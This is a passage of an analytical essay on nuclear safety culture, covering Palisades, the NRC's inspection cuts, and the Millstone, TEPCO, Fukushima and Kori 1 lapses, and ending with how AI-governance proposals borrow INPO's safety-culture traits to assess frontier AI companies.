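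Palisades had a poor reputation before Holtec arrived. In 2012, when the utility Entergy owned the plant, the NRC warned that people there often dismissed safety concerns, according to The National's *Palisades proposes method to retrieve 'tipped nuclear fuel assembly', but concerns remain* (2026). In 2025 a worker fell into the pool of water above the reactor. In July 2026 inspectors examined safety awareness among the staff. On 30 August a fuel assembly tipped over while workers were loading fuel, which stopped the restart. Nine of 15 candidates failed the reactor operator exam that summer.

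In October the NRC (2026) announced that it had sent Holtec a chilling effect letter. The inspection had found a safety conscious work environment at Palisades overall, but a chilled one in two departments, supply chain and quality assurance. The NRC said employees there were "hesitant to raise safety concerns using all available avenues without fear of retaliation", according to The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026). The agency said it had found no violations and no significant safety issues at the plant, but was concerned about the effect on the two departments.

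The supply chain and quality assurance departments don't run the reactor, but both matter at a plant that is coming back from decommissioning. Supply chain staff buy parts and need to be able to say that a part is late or isn't what the supplier claims. Quality assurance staff check other people's work, so an employee there who is afraid to report a fault isn't doing the job. A plant-wide survey average could easily have hidden problems in both departments.

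Because the NRC found no violation, critics and supporters could each read the letter as support for their view. Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who advises the campaign group Don't Waste Michigan, thought it ironic that the NRC had just let Holtec go ahead with retrieving the tipped fuel. But the NRC had judged the retrieval method on its engineering, and fear in the purchasing department is not a reason to leave a fuel assembly leaning in a reactor. His broader complaint is stronger. The tipped fuel, the failed examinations and the chilled departments came within a few months of one another at a company new to running reactors, and each has its own remedy. Davis-Besse's managers also dealt with their problems one at a time. No public evidence shows that the three problems at Palisades share a cause, but somebody should check whether they do.

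Holtec had 30 days to produce a plan, which it submitted in November. Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* describes town hall meetings, posters, and video and audio messages from senior staff. These measures are easy to carry out and to show to an inspector, and Davis-Besse also had posters. The more useful part of the plan is a team that will interview workers in December, report in January and speak to the workers again in February.

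The rules for the team are good. Plant staff may arrange meetings and supply records, but they may not choose who gets an interview, sit in on the interviews or change the findings. The plant can replace an evaluator who has a conflict of interest. The plan requires evaluators to be independent "of the affected departments and of decisions under review", but it doesn't require them to come from outside Holtec, so a Holtec manager from another site would seem to qualify. Frightened employees may be reluctant to talk to anyone on the company's payroll.

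The timetable is also short. The February interviews can show whether the team heard people correctly and whether managers have begun to act, but not whether the fear has gone, for which the NRC's manual allows 18 months. Holtec's contract date is a month after the interviews. Employees who talk to the team in December will know that the company has a deadline and that their answers could embarrass it, much like the staff consultants interviewed at Davis-Besse in 2003. Fadi Diya, the chief nuclear officer Holtec had chosen that July, wrote to the NRC of "a perceived fear of retaliation". The wording is accurate, since nobody has shown that retaliation took place, but managers who think the fear is only a misunderstanding are likely to respond with more posters.

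By November workers had retrieved the tipped assembly and loaded the fuel, but the plant was not yet generating power. Under the NRC's manual, a plant leaving decommissioning stays in a special restart programme until an NRC panel transfers it to the Reactor Oversight Process. If the letter is still open then, Palisades will have a theme from its first assessment.

### Fewer hours and a higher bar

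On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the largest change to the Reactor Oversight Process since it began. The staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) had proposed cutting routine inspection of a typical site by 38 per cent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245.

| Type of inspection | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Change |
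|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency planning | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Problem resolution, events and reported figures | 327 | 165 | −49% |

The staff had proposed abolishing the team inspection of each plant's corrective action programme, but the commissioners kept it in its reduced form, every three years. The commissioners cut engineering inspections more than the staff had proposed. The staff wanted a yearly inspection of 175 hours, down from the present average of 280, but the NRC will now do it every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year.

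The staff's main reason was that plants have become safer. Accident precursors fell by about 60 per cent in 25 years. Since 2020 plants have had about half as many scrams a year as in the scheme's first five years, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. The average number of findings above green each year has been about 70 per cent lower since 2015 than before, partly because the NRC changed its thresholds for security. Inspection hours fell by only 7 per cent over the same 25 years. Congress and Executive Order 14300 had also directed the agency to inspect more efficiently.

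This is a reasonable case for some reduction. Precursors and scrams are fairly objective, and the staff gave less weight to green findings because inspectors in different regions had applied the criteria differently. But the staff also admitted that nobody can calculate how many hours of inspection a given level of performance requires. Inspections may be part of why performance improved, and even an inspection that finds nothing may have made a company check its own work beforehand.

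The staff's own list of drawbacks includes some of the most specific objections to the cuts. The staff warned that smaller teams might miss hidden design faults, that cutting some inspections might look like a loss of interest in safety, and that less inspection could delay the discovery of early signs of declining performance. Someone at the NRC also formally dissented from the new criteria for recording findings, but the agency has not published the dissent. The sign-off sheet shows that the official for Region III, which covers Michigan, did not concur with the paper.

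Those new criteria may affect safety culture more than the lost hours do. Inspectors will now document a green finding only if the fault had an actual impact, such as causing a scram or putting a safety system out of action. A fault will usually count as minor if it might have caused trouble later, or if it reduced a safety margin but left the equipment able to work. The NRC accepts in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* that there will be fewer documented findings of very low significance. It wants clearer and more consistent decisions, which the new criteria will probably produce.

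But weak safety culture often shows first in faults of this kind. Before 2002, the clogged filters and repeated cleaning at Davis-Besse had not yet disabled anything important. At Chernobyl, the blocked emergency cooling played no part in the accident, but INSAG still counted it against the plant. Under the new criteria, an inspector who saw a similar fault today would often tell the company to fix it and leave it out of the report. With no finding, the fault would get no label and would not count towards a theme.

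If inspectors find faults in proportion to the time they spend looking, a 38 per cent cut in hours would also reduce the invented plant's totals of 20, 21 and 22 findings to about 12, 13 and 14. The plant would never have a theme, even though it was no better run. To reach 20 findings under the new hours, it would need enough faults to have produced about 32 under the old ones, or about 43 if the new criteria also removed a quarter of the findings.

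These figures are only illustrative. The NRC has tried to cut the least productive inspections, so findings should fall proportionally less than inspection hours. But under the staff's plan it has also cut its work on problem resolution by about half, and the procedure for that work had produced 972 findings in ten years, more than any other. The staff listed a possible effect on cross-cutting issues among the drawbacks of the new criteria but did not estimate its size.

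The obvious remedy is to lower the thresholds. Lowering them in proportion to the hours would give about 12 findings for human performance and seven for problem resolution, before adjusting for the new criteria. In January the commissioners asked the staff to review the thresholds again, but the manual chapter published in May, after the cuts, still sets them at 20 and 12.

The NRC has other ways to notice a problem. Under the manual, staff can raise a possible culture concern informally if similar findings increase for more than one quarter, or if the resident inspectors are worried. They also consider INPO's conclusions, but do not mention them in letters to companies. Chilling effect letters do not depend on the number of findings, so they may become more important, but inspectors still need time to interview people. The commissioners narrowed the three-yearly team inspection to the corrective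 action programme. This may leave most of the routine checking of the work environment to the two resident inspectors, who are also taking over tasks from the regional specialists.

The commissioners told the staff to assess the combined effect of these changes and said the agency could restore inspections if safety performance declined significantly. The staff aim to finish their review of the new inspections by December 2028. If a plant's safety habits began to worsen in 2026, it might not have had more scrams or precursors by then, since Davis-Besse kept its green ratings for about two years while the hole was growing.

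## Other lapses: Millstone, Tokyo Electric, Fukushima and Kori

At Davis-Besse, the evidence was in separate files and nobody put it together. In four other cases, from the United States, Japan and South Korea, somebody had the essential facts, but other people suppressed them, ignored them or decided that acting on them could wait. Only one of the four, Fukushima Daiichi, ended in an accident.

### Millstone: a diagnosis the managers already had

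From the late 1980s, employees at Millstone, a Connecticut plant with three reactors, took an unusually large number of safety concerns to the NRC and complained that managers harassed people who raised them. Inspectors confirmed many of the complaints and cited the owner, Northeast Utilities, but by the mid-1990s the NRC was still receiving about 50 allegations a year.

All three Millstone reactors had shut down by early 1996. That October, the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for protecting employees from retaliation and to pay outsiders to oversee the work (NRC, 1996). The outsiders needed the NRC's approval, could not have worked on Millstone before, and reported to both the agency and the company. Holtec's plan for Palisades, thirty years later, does not require outsiders.

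In terms the industry adopted later, Millstone lacked an environment for raising concerns. The NRC's review group concluded that the plant had not tolerated dissent for several years. It also found that the vast majority of employees' concerns had little significance for safety, although many involved potentially important faults in procedures or quality checks, and a few did matter for safety. This may be part of how such a plant goes wrong, because a manager who finds that most complaints are minor can easily come to see the people who complain as a nuisance and dismiss their serious complaints too. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites three investigations that traced Millstone's accumulated safety problems to workers' fear of retaliation. The NRC fined the owner $2.1 million, then a record, and the cost of repairs and lost output nearly bankrupted the company.

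Assessors repeatedly identified the management problems at Millstone over five years, but they reported to the managers they were criticising. In August 1991 a company task group reported a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers. In May 1995 outside evaluators told the company that attitudes from the 1980s still got in the way of finding and fixing problems. In January 1996 another company report blamed an "arrogant" management style, and in July, according to the NRC, a fourth assessment concluded that top managers had not led effectively. The NRC's group wrote that none of its own findings were new.

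The NRC had been slow as well. The Day's *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems* recounts that the agency documented faults without concluding that together they showed a serious problem, and cracked down only after pressure from the press and politicians. The NRC did set up its review group in December 1995 and put Millstone on its watch list, for plants that needed closer attention, in January 1996, before *Time* magazine ran a cover story on the plant that March. But by then the complaints were several years old.

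Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 later, while Unit 1 never ran again. In 1999 the NRC cited Millstone's owner for three violations involving discrimination but did not fine it, because the company had made substantial improvements. The agency also lifted the order for outside oversight.

### Tokyo Electric: cracks in the English version only

On 3 July 2000 a man who worked for a consultant to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) wrote to the Japanese nuclear regulator, giving his real name and address. He reported that TEPCO had falsified records of cracks in the shroud at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. The shroud is a steel cylinder around the reactor core that directs the flow of cooling water.

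The regulator asked TEPCO about it the next day, and TEPCO replied within hours that it couldn't confirm the problem. An inspection that September found nothing. According to unnamed sources in The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), the regulator gave TEPCO the man's name, against government policy, while saying publicly that it had protected him. It then exchanged letters with the company for more than a year. A source quoted in Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* said officials didn't ask General Electric, whose staff had done some of the inspections, until November 2001. TEPCO dates its joint investigation with General Electric to March 2002.

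The public learned of the matter on 29 August 2002, almost 26 months after the letter. TEPCO listed 29 suspect records from the late 1980s and the 1990s. They covered 13 reactors according to The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002), though Modern Power Systems counted eight. TEPCO eventually admitted to improper conduct in 16 cases. One entry in its *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* concerns the shroud at Fukushima Daiichi, where inspectors found cracks in 1993, 1995 and 1996. The English version of the inspection report mentioned signs of cracks but the Japanese version left them out, which is hard to explain as an oversight. General Electric had to supply some documents because TEPCO had destroyed its copies a year after the inspections.

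The regulator maintained that the cracks had not made the reactors unsafe. Staff at TEPCO may have thought so too, and concluded that reporting them would only bring trouble. Trouble did follow. *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation*, Hanaoka's study of the affair, describes how so many reactors had to stop for new inspections that TEPCO's region came close to a power shortage in the summer of 2003. But a decision that a crack is harmless should be reported so that someone else can check it. Under the later list of traits, TEPCO failed in safety communication and in identifying problems.

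A staff survey would probably have missed this, since few people handled the records and those who did had reason to keep quiet. An assessor who compared the English and Japanese reports would have found it quickly. The regulator had a better source than either, an informant who had signed his name, but it sent his allegation to the company he was accusing.

The disclosures of 2002 were also incomplete. Dawn reported that TEPCO later found that technical data at its three nuclear plants had been falsified nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002. The company looked only because the ministry ordered a review after more false data came to light. By then the time limit for prosecution had passed.

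### Fukushima Daiichi: waiting for better proof

At 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, and the plant lost its outside electricity. Diesel generators started, but about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site and destroyed most of the generators and the pumps that drew in seawater for cooling. Without power the operators could not remove the decay heat. According to TEPCO's later analysis, fuel damage began in Unit 1 that evening, in Unit 3 on 13 March and in Unit 2 on 14 March. Hydrogen exploded in three of the reactor buildings.

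The reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi stood 10 metres above the sea, and the tsunami of March 2011 rose to about 14. Three years earlier, TEPCO had seen an estimate that a tsunami there could reach a similar height.

| Date | Estimated height of a tsunami at the plant | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 metres, from the 1960 Chilean earthquake | It designed the plant to this height. |
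| 2002 | 5.4 to 5.7 metres, under new guidelines from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | It raised pumps and made buildings more watertight. |
| 2008 | 8.4 to 15.7 metres, from a trial calculation for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima | It asked the society to review the method, and built nothing. |
| 7 March 2011 | Up to about 10 metres or more, in a paper for the regulator | It promised to review its precautions by mid-April. |

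The early figures come from a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. Japan Press Weekly (2011) reported that TEPCO made the 2008 calculation public only in August 2011, five months after the accident. In June 2009, a government tsunami expert challenged a regulatory panel for ignoring evidence of a huge ninth-century tsunami.

In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, TEPCO argued that the calculation was a voluntary exercise that moved a known earthquake to a stretch of coast where none like it had happened. Scientists did disagree, and nobody predicted an earthquake as large as the one that came. But TEPCO wanted proof of the danger before it spent money on defences. Under conservative bias, an attribute that INPO listed the following year, it would have had to show that the plant was safe without them. Precautions short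 of a huge sea wall might have helped. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6, which did not depend on the seawater pumps, kept working.

Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed a commission that interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it. NISA had also let TEPCO decide when to strengthen the plant against earthquakes, and the company had done none of the work on Units 1 to 3. The commission attributed the root causes to the system, not to any individual's competence.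 Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* highlights the commission's term for the relationship, "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

Other investigators mostly agreed. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares four inquiries and finds that nearly all of them identified weak oversight and the lack of a safety culture, though TEPCO's own inquiry differed on some points. Their agreement is some evidence for these findings because the bodies that set up the inquiries distrusted one another and expected biased results. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research institute, reached the more technical conclusion that the plant would have survived if its owner and regulator had followed international practice on tsunamis.

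An ordinary assessment of safety culture would probably not have caught the problem. TEPCO had not published the 2008 figure, so an assessor would have had to ask for the latest studies of natural hazards, understand them, and ask what the company had done about them. Interviews about teamwork and trust would not have uncovered those studies. In 1991 INSAG had asked whether organisations checked old safety analyses against new findings, and that question would have been much more useful than the general ones.

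### Onagawa: how much was culture and how much was height

Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant, up the coast, was closer to the earthquake's epicentre but shut down safely. Ryu and Meshkati (2014) compared it with TEPCO's two plants in the area, Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini, which had reactors of similar type and age, faced similar conditions and answered to the same regulator. They attributed the difference in outcome to the two companies' safety cultures.

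The direct reason Onagawa survived the tsunami is that it stood higher than Fukushima Daiichi. Eco-Business' *Japanese nuclear plant survived tsunami, offers clues* credits a past Tohoku Electric executive who insisted on an embankment much higher than others thought necessary. The ground was nearly 15 metres above the sea. The earthquake lowered it by about a metre, and the water stopped roughly a metre below it. One of the plant's outside power lines also survived the earthquake, which was partly luck.

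Those who credit culture reply that people chose the height. The Conversation's *10 years after Fukushima, safety is still nuclear power's greatest challenge* says that Onagawa's operator studied disasters elsewhere, including one in Chile in 2010, and contrasts this with TEPCO's error-prone tsunami assessment. *Learning from non-failure of Onagawa nuclear power station (2020)* follows the plant from the choice of its site onwards and attributes its survival to its nuclear safety, earthquake and tsunami cultures.

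This evidence is thinner than the confident conclusions suggest. *Why You Haven't Heard About Onagawa Nuclear Power Station* (Ryu and Meshkati, 2014), the longer version of the comparison, began as a student's term paper for a human factors course. That doesn't make it wrong, but it covers only a few plants. The 2020 study started from a plant known to have survived and looked for the reasons, the reverse of starting from a wrecked plant and looking for faults. One executive's stubbornness decades before the tsunami may also be poor evidence of how the company's staff behaved in 2011.

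Fukushima Daini further complicates the argument that TEPCO's culture caused the accident at Daiichi. TEPCO owned Daini too, and the tsunami also damaged it, but its operators improvised and brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown.

Onagawa's survival is strong evidence against blaming the accident on Japanese culture. The parliamentary commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that its fundamental causes lay in Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority, and that other Japanese in the same position might well have done the same. But Tohoku's managers were also Japanese, worked under the same regulator and faced the same ocean, so the cause must have been narrower than national culture. The most defensible reading is that Onagawa survived because of its height, which came from a willingness to pay for more margin than the estimates required. One plant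 can't show whether that willingness reflected the company's culture or one man's character.

### Kori 1: a blackout that staff erased

On the evening of 9 February 2012, eleven months after Fukushima, Kori 1 in South Korea lost all power for 12 minutes. The reactor was already shut down for maintenance. Two of its three connections to the grid and one of its emergency diesel generators were out of service when a worker testing equipment mistakenly cut the third connection. The standby generator failed to start because of a fault in its air supply. Laka's *Loss of shutdown cooling due to station blackout during refueling outage* records that the reactor went without cooling for 19 minutes and its water warmed from 37°C to 58°C. Staff reconnected the plant to the grid, and nobody was harmed.

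The plant's manager then decided not to report the event, although the law required it, and had the records deleted. Prosecutors later indicted five senior engineers. According to the prosecutors' account in The Korea Times' *5 engineers indicted for attempting to cover up blackout at nuclear plant* (2012), the five met in the control room and agreed to conceal the blackout because they expected punishment and public criticism. They left the failed generator unrepaired until 13 February, since a repair would have exposed the cover-up. This put the plant in more danger than the original mistake had, because on 10 February it began moving fuel without a working emergency generator.

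The missing traits were leaders' accountability and honest communication. Kori 1 was the first South Korean reactor to win a licence extension. The regulator said one cause of the lapse was the pressure its manager felt to keep a perfect record, according to World Nuclear News' *Safety culture questions after loss of power at Kori 1* (2012). An assessor's interviews might have revealed that pressure, though a culture survey would not have detected the deleted files.

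The concealed blackout came to light by chance. Nakano reports in *Korean nuclear plant systematically covered up power glitch* that a member of the Busan city assembly heard about it in a restaurant conversation and began asking questions. An official from the regulator who was working at the plant had been unaware of it for more than a month. The plant manager lost his job and the operating company's chief executive resigned, according to World Nuclear News' *Kim resigns over Kori*.

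In June the company invited a team of international experts. IAEA (2012) reported that the team found shortcomings in safety culture and noted that the plant's internal oversight had failed to reveal the blackout. The team also found committed staff, equipment in good condition and very open discussions. A team that came in January, before the blackout, might well have recorded only these strengths.

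### When the regulator has the same fault

The lists of traits were written mainly with plant operators in mind, but the regulator also failed in each of the four cases. At Millstone, the NRC's review group found six weaknesses in how the agency had handled allegations, including that some staff felt allegations were a burden that distracted them from more important work. NISA treated the tsunami as TEPCO's responsibility. South Korea's regulator, which had become independent only four months before the Kori blackout, partly in response to Fukushima, missed the blackout even though it had someone on site.

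In Japan the fault extended to the government. After the oil crises of the 1970s, politicians made nuclear power a national goal and gave its regulation to the same bureaucracy that promoted it. The parliamentary commission also found that TEPCO strongly influenced its regulators, and the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) repeats this criticism in its ten-year review. An assessor who scored TEPCO on ten traits could have correctly recorded that its managers obeyed the regulator's requirements on tsunamis, but the finding would have been useless because TEPCO had influenced the regulator.

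Lee (2013), in *A Revisit to the Recent Human Error Events in Nuclear Power Plants*, compares Kori with an earlier warning from Japan. In 1999, workers at a fuel factory run by the company JCO set off Japan's first accidental nuclear chain reaction. They had broken the rules, but they did not know the danger, and the company had changed the procedure without approval five years earlier. The authorities prosecuted six employees and closed the factory, but did nothing about the industry's close ties to its regulator. Lee, a researcher at South Korea's atomic energy institute, concludes that investigators should find a specific weakness and fix it, because a general recommendation to improve safety culture doesn't identify what needs to change.

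INSAG's 2017 report, *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems*, extends the idea of layered protection from equipment to institutions. It calls for a strong industry, a strong regulator and strong outsiders, such as parliaments, local communities and the press, each able to notice when another is failing. This approach fits these cases better than a list of traits for operators does. Outsiders helped expose the lapses at Kori, through the restaurant conversation, and at Millstone, through press coverage.

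Layers of institutions can also share a mistaken belief, just as layers of equipment can depend on the same power supply. The remedy is to compare plants. Tsunami specialists later pointed out that nuclear plants a short distance apart on Japan's coast had very different design conditions, for no good reason. Anyone with access to the licensing files could have questioned these differences before 2011 without having to judge anyone's attitude.

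A regulator's legal independence matters, but it is not enough, since the NRC was legally independent during the Millstone years. Allison Macfarlane, the former NRC chair, told Nilsen she feared the United States would follow Japan's habit of letting the utility inspect itself.

### Plants with the same signs and no accident

Investigators usually diagnose a poor safety culture after something has gone wrong, as they did at Chernobyl and Davis-Besse. They don't examine plants that have the same habits but no accident. If such plants are common, the habits may explain very little about why accidents happen.

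There is evidence that such lapses are fairly common. In June 1996, while Millstone was in trouble, an independent team reported on Maine Yankee, another New England plant. According to the Portland Public Library's index of the local press (1996), the team found that fear of retaliation discouraged workers from raising safety concerns and that many believed the plant's survival depended on low costs and high output. The company released the report only after someone sent a copy to a campaign group. Maine Yankee never had a serious accident. TEPCO falsified records at three plants, and only one of them had a meltdown. Lee cites an analysis that linked more than 70 per cent of unplanned reactor shutdowns in South Korea in the 2000s to organisational problems. Because these problems are so common, finding them at a plant does little to show whether it is more dangerous than others.

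Accidents are so rare, however, that counting them can't settle the matter either way. Suppose that 100 of 400 reactors show the signs of a weak culture, and that this makes a serious accident four times as likely, at 4 in 1,000 over ten years instead of 1 in 1,000. The expected number of accidents is then

100 × 0.004 = 0.4 at reactors with the signs, and 300 × 0.001 = 0.3 at the others.

Even if the signs quadruple the risk, 996 in 1,000 of the reactors that show them would get through the decade without an accident, and three accidents in seven would happen at reactors without them. Maine Yankee's clean record is therefore poor evidence that the signs mean nothing. One accident at a plant with the signs is also weak evidence that they matter. The chance that a given accident happens at such a plant is 57 per cent if the signs quadruple the risk and 25 per cent if they are irrelevant, so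 one such accident only slightly more than doubles the odds that the signs matter.

One reply is to use only evidence recorded before the event. Millstone's assessors wrote their first report in 1991, and TEPCO did its calculation in 2008. This removes the suspicion that investigators invented the signs afterwards, but it leaves out the plants where similar warnings were not followed by a serious failure. Another reply is to count smaller failures, which are more frequent. The NRC did this when it compared its cross-cutting themes with later accident precursors, though it did not separate culture from other weaknesses.

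The best reply to the sceptic is that some of these signs are failures in themselves, whether or not an accident follows. Managers who punish an engineer for reporting a fault, or delete the record of a blackout, have disabled the means by which others learn that the plant is in danger. An inspector would not excuse a disconnected fire alarm because the building had not burned down. On this view, the plants the sceptic says were left out of the count were also in a bad state and avoided accidents by luck.

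That argument works well for Millstone, the falsified records and Kori, where the conduct was specific and provable. It works less well for Fukushima, where TEPCO's managers were weighing an uncertain estimate and nobody had forbidden them to wait. It also doesn't support an overall score, because a low average for trust isn't evidence of a specific act, such as disconnecting an alarm. Staff at some plants that look sound may have concealed lapses. Kori 1 would still have looked sound, with a clean record and a newly extended licence, if not for the conversation in the restaurant.

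## Nuclear indicators in proposals for AI companies

Since 2023 several writers on AI risk have proposed judging frontier AI developers by the signs that assessors look for at nuclear plants. Most borrowed the IAEA's definition of safety culture and the names of a few traits, but much less of the routine that makes the traits usable at a plant, such as staff interviews, a log of overdue repairs and inspectors who return the next day. The most detailed scores for named companies are based on what those companies have published.

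### What the proposals took from nuclear power

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) says that organisations with strong safety cultures often have committed leaders, individuals who all take responsibility for safety, and open discussion of problems without fear of retribution. INPO lists the same traits under slightly different names. The paper also recommends a questioning attitude, citing Chernobyl, where safety measures had not dealt with the reactor's design flaws or poor procedures. The example is imperfect, because the designers had not properly told the crew about the fault in the control rods. Testers at an AI company could be just as badly informed if another team holds the results they need.

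David Manheim's *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, also from 2023, is mainly about safety culture. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, cites both Manheim and the IAEA and treats a strong safety culture as something auditors could check. The model is the IAEA's site visit, in which assessors read documents and examine employees' attitudes and understanding of risks, and how the organisation communicates and allocates resources.

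*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) covers nuclear practice in more detail. It quotes the IAEA's 2016 definition, which adds behaviours to INSAG's characteristics and attitudes, and describes the agency's Operational Safety Review Teams. These international experts watch staff follow operating procedures, read documents, interview and survey people, and examine the organisation's past decisions. Wasil and colleagues would require developers of high-risk AI to prove to a regulator that they keep risks below set limits. One illustrative limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of AI-enabled biological weapons causing a major global security risk. The proof would include evidence about safety culture, information security and emergency plans.

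Wasil and colleagues went further than nuclear practice in suggesting that a developer might have to receive "sufficiently high scores" on independent assessments of its safety culture. The IAEA, the NRC and Britain's regulator have all avoided setting a pass mark. The manual that Wasil and colleagues cite is for self-assessment, which an organisation does in order to improve. Employees would answer differently if there were a pass mark, because they would know that their company's permission to operate might depend on their answers.

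Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of AI companies with no pass mark. Auditors would see governance records and other private material, interview staff, and report on the whole organisation as well as its models. They would examine governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, review major releases and serious incidents when they happen, and monitor fast-changing systems continuously. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels, showing how far the auditor had to rely on the company's word. The paper draws on aviation, nuclear power and similar industries for the lessons that near misses are often early warnings and that people who report problems need independence and protection from retaliation. It also found that, as of December 2025, outside assessors of AI companies seldom looked at safety culture.

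In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew eight lessons from voluntary safety schemes, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They turned these into five recommendations for industry consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies run, and two for national regulators. They argue that a voluntary scheme can use the companies' expertise without burdening them too heavily.

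Other researchers have looked for signs of safety culture in the companies' safety frameworks, the published policies on how developers will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Three criteria concern culture: "tone from the top" (leaders' commitment), risk culture in daily work, and "speak-up culture". The terms sound more like a bank's than INPO's, but the first and last correspond closely to nuclear traits.

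The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also uses the phrase "healthy risk culture". One of its measures asks signatories to promote such a culture. In its examples, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, managers act on internal reports, and an anonymous survey finds staff comfortable raising concerns. The survey is taken directly from nuclear safety assessments. The examples are optional, so a company can follow the code without running a survey. The code also has a more modest aim than INSAG, which wanted safety to be an overriding priority. It requires a reasoned and balanced approach from the people responsible for risk.

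Some writers drew lessons from nuclear accidents instead of using the lists of traits. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan before Fukushima. TEPCO's handling of its 2008 tsunami estimate is a fair example. The paper recommends that the voluntary AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, include guidance on avoiding this habit and require developers to record why they accepted a risk.

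Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compared AI companies with Three Mile Island, the Challenger space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the way a breach of safety norms comes to seem normal because nothing bad has happened yet. Barkett, Graham and colleagues proposed that companies put safety objections in writing, answer them in writing and pass them to somebody outside the chain of managers under pressure to release the product. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, drew on many of the same disasters and recommended giving critics real influence and studying near misses closely, though they are wary of the idea that a company can install a culture.

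Some of the same people wrote these proposals, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Siméon Campos worked on *Affirmative safety* and the scoring of company frameworks. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos worked on the scoring and contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Robert Trager also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* and wrote about industry bodies.

### The ten traits, one by one

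The table compares the proposals with INPO's ten traits. "On paper" means that a company's published promises have been scored without anyone checking whether the company keeps them.

| INPO's trait | Who has borrowed it | What it would look like at an AI company | Evidence available to an outsider now | Applied to a real company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accountability | Hendrycks and colleagues; Stelling and colleagues | A named person answers for each serious risk. | Published frameworks | On paper. Microsoft scored highest, with 75%. |
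| Questioning attitude | Hendrycks and colleagues; Barkett and colleagues | Staff investigate odd behaviour by a model instead of filing it under a known risk. | Incident reports that companies choose to publish | No |
| Safety communication | Wasil and colleagues; Stelling and colleagues | Test results reach senior managers and the board, including bad ones. | Frameworks that name who receives which report | On paper. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 75%. |
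| Leadership accountability | Hendrycks and colleagues; Wasil and colleagues; Stelling and colleagues; the EU code | Leaders commit themselves to safety and pay for it. | Public statements, but rarely budgets | On paper. Four companies scored 50%. |
| Decision-making | Wasil and colleagues; Barkett and colleagues; Stelling and colleagues | A model goes out only after somebody has shown that it is safe. | Published release rules; announced delays | On paper. Ten of the 12 scored 50% or more for their release rules. |
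| Respectful work environment | **Nobody, from nuclear power.** Kroll and colleagues reach a similar idea through research on teams. | Junior staff contradict senior staff in meetings. | None without access | No |
| Continuous learning | Kierans and colleagues; Barkett and colleagues; Kroll and colleagues | The company changes its practice after its own near misses and other companies'. | Published incident reports | No |
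| Problem identification and resolution | Wasil and colleagues and Barkett and colleagues, in part | A log gives each problem a rank, a cause, an owner and a due date. | None without access | No |
| Environment for raising concerns | Hendrycks and colleagues; Stelling and colleagues; Brundage and colleagues; Barkett and colleagues; the EU code | Staff report problems without fear, and somebody answers them. | Published policies; accounts by people who have left | On paper. Anthropic and G42 scored 90%. |
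| Work processes | **Nobody.** | Staff follow the agreed steps for a test when the release is late. | None without access | No |

The borrowed traits are mostly ones that a company can describe in a policy. An assessor has to be on site to observe work processes and whether the work environment is respectful. Wasil and colleagues mention that IAEA teams watch staff follow operating procedures, but they don't say which procedures an assessor should watch at an AI company. For example, if testers have to run a fixed set of checks for dangerous abilities before a release, an assessor could ask how often they leave the set unfinished and who agreed to it.

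The more serious omission is the corrective action programme, whose records supplied much of the useful evidence at nuclear plants. The proposal for written objections and answers comes closest to such a programme, but it covers disagreements between people, while most entries in a plant's records are about problems such as leaking valves and confusing instructions.

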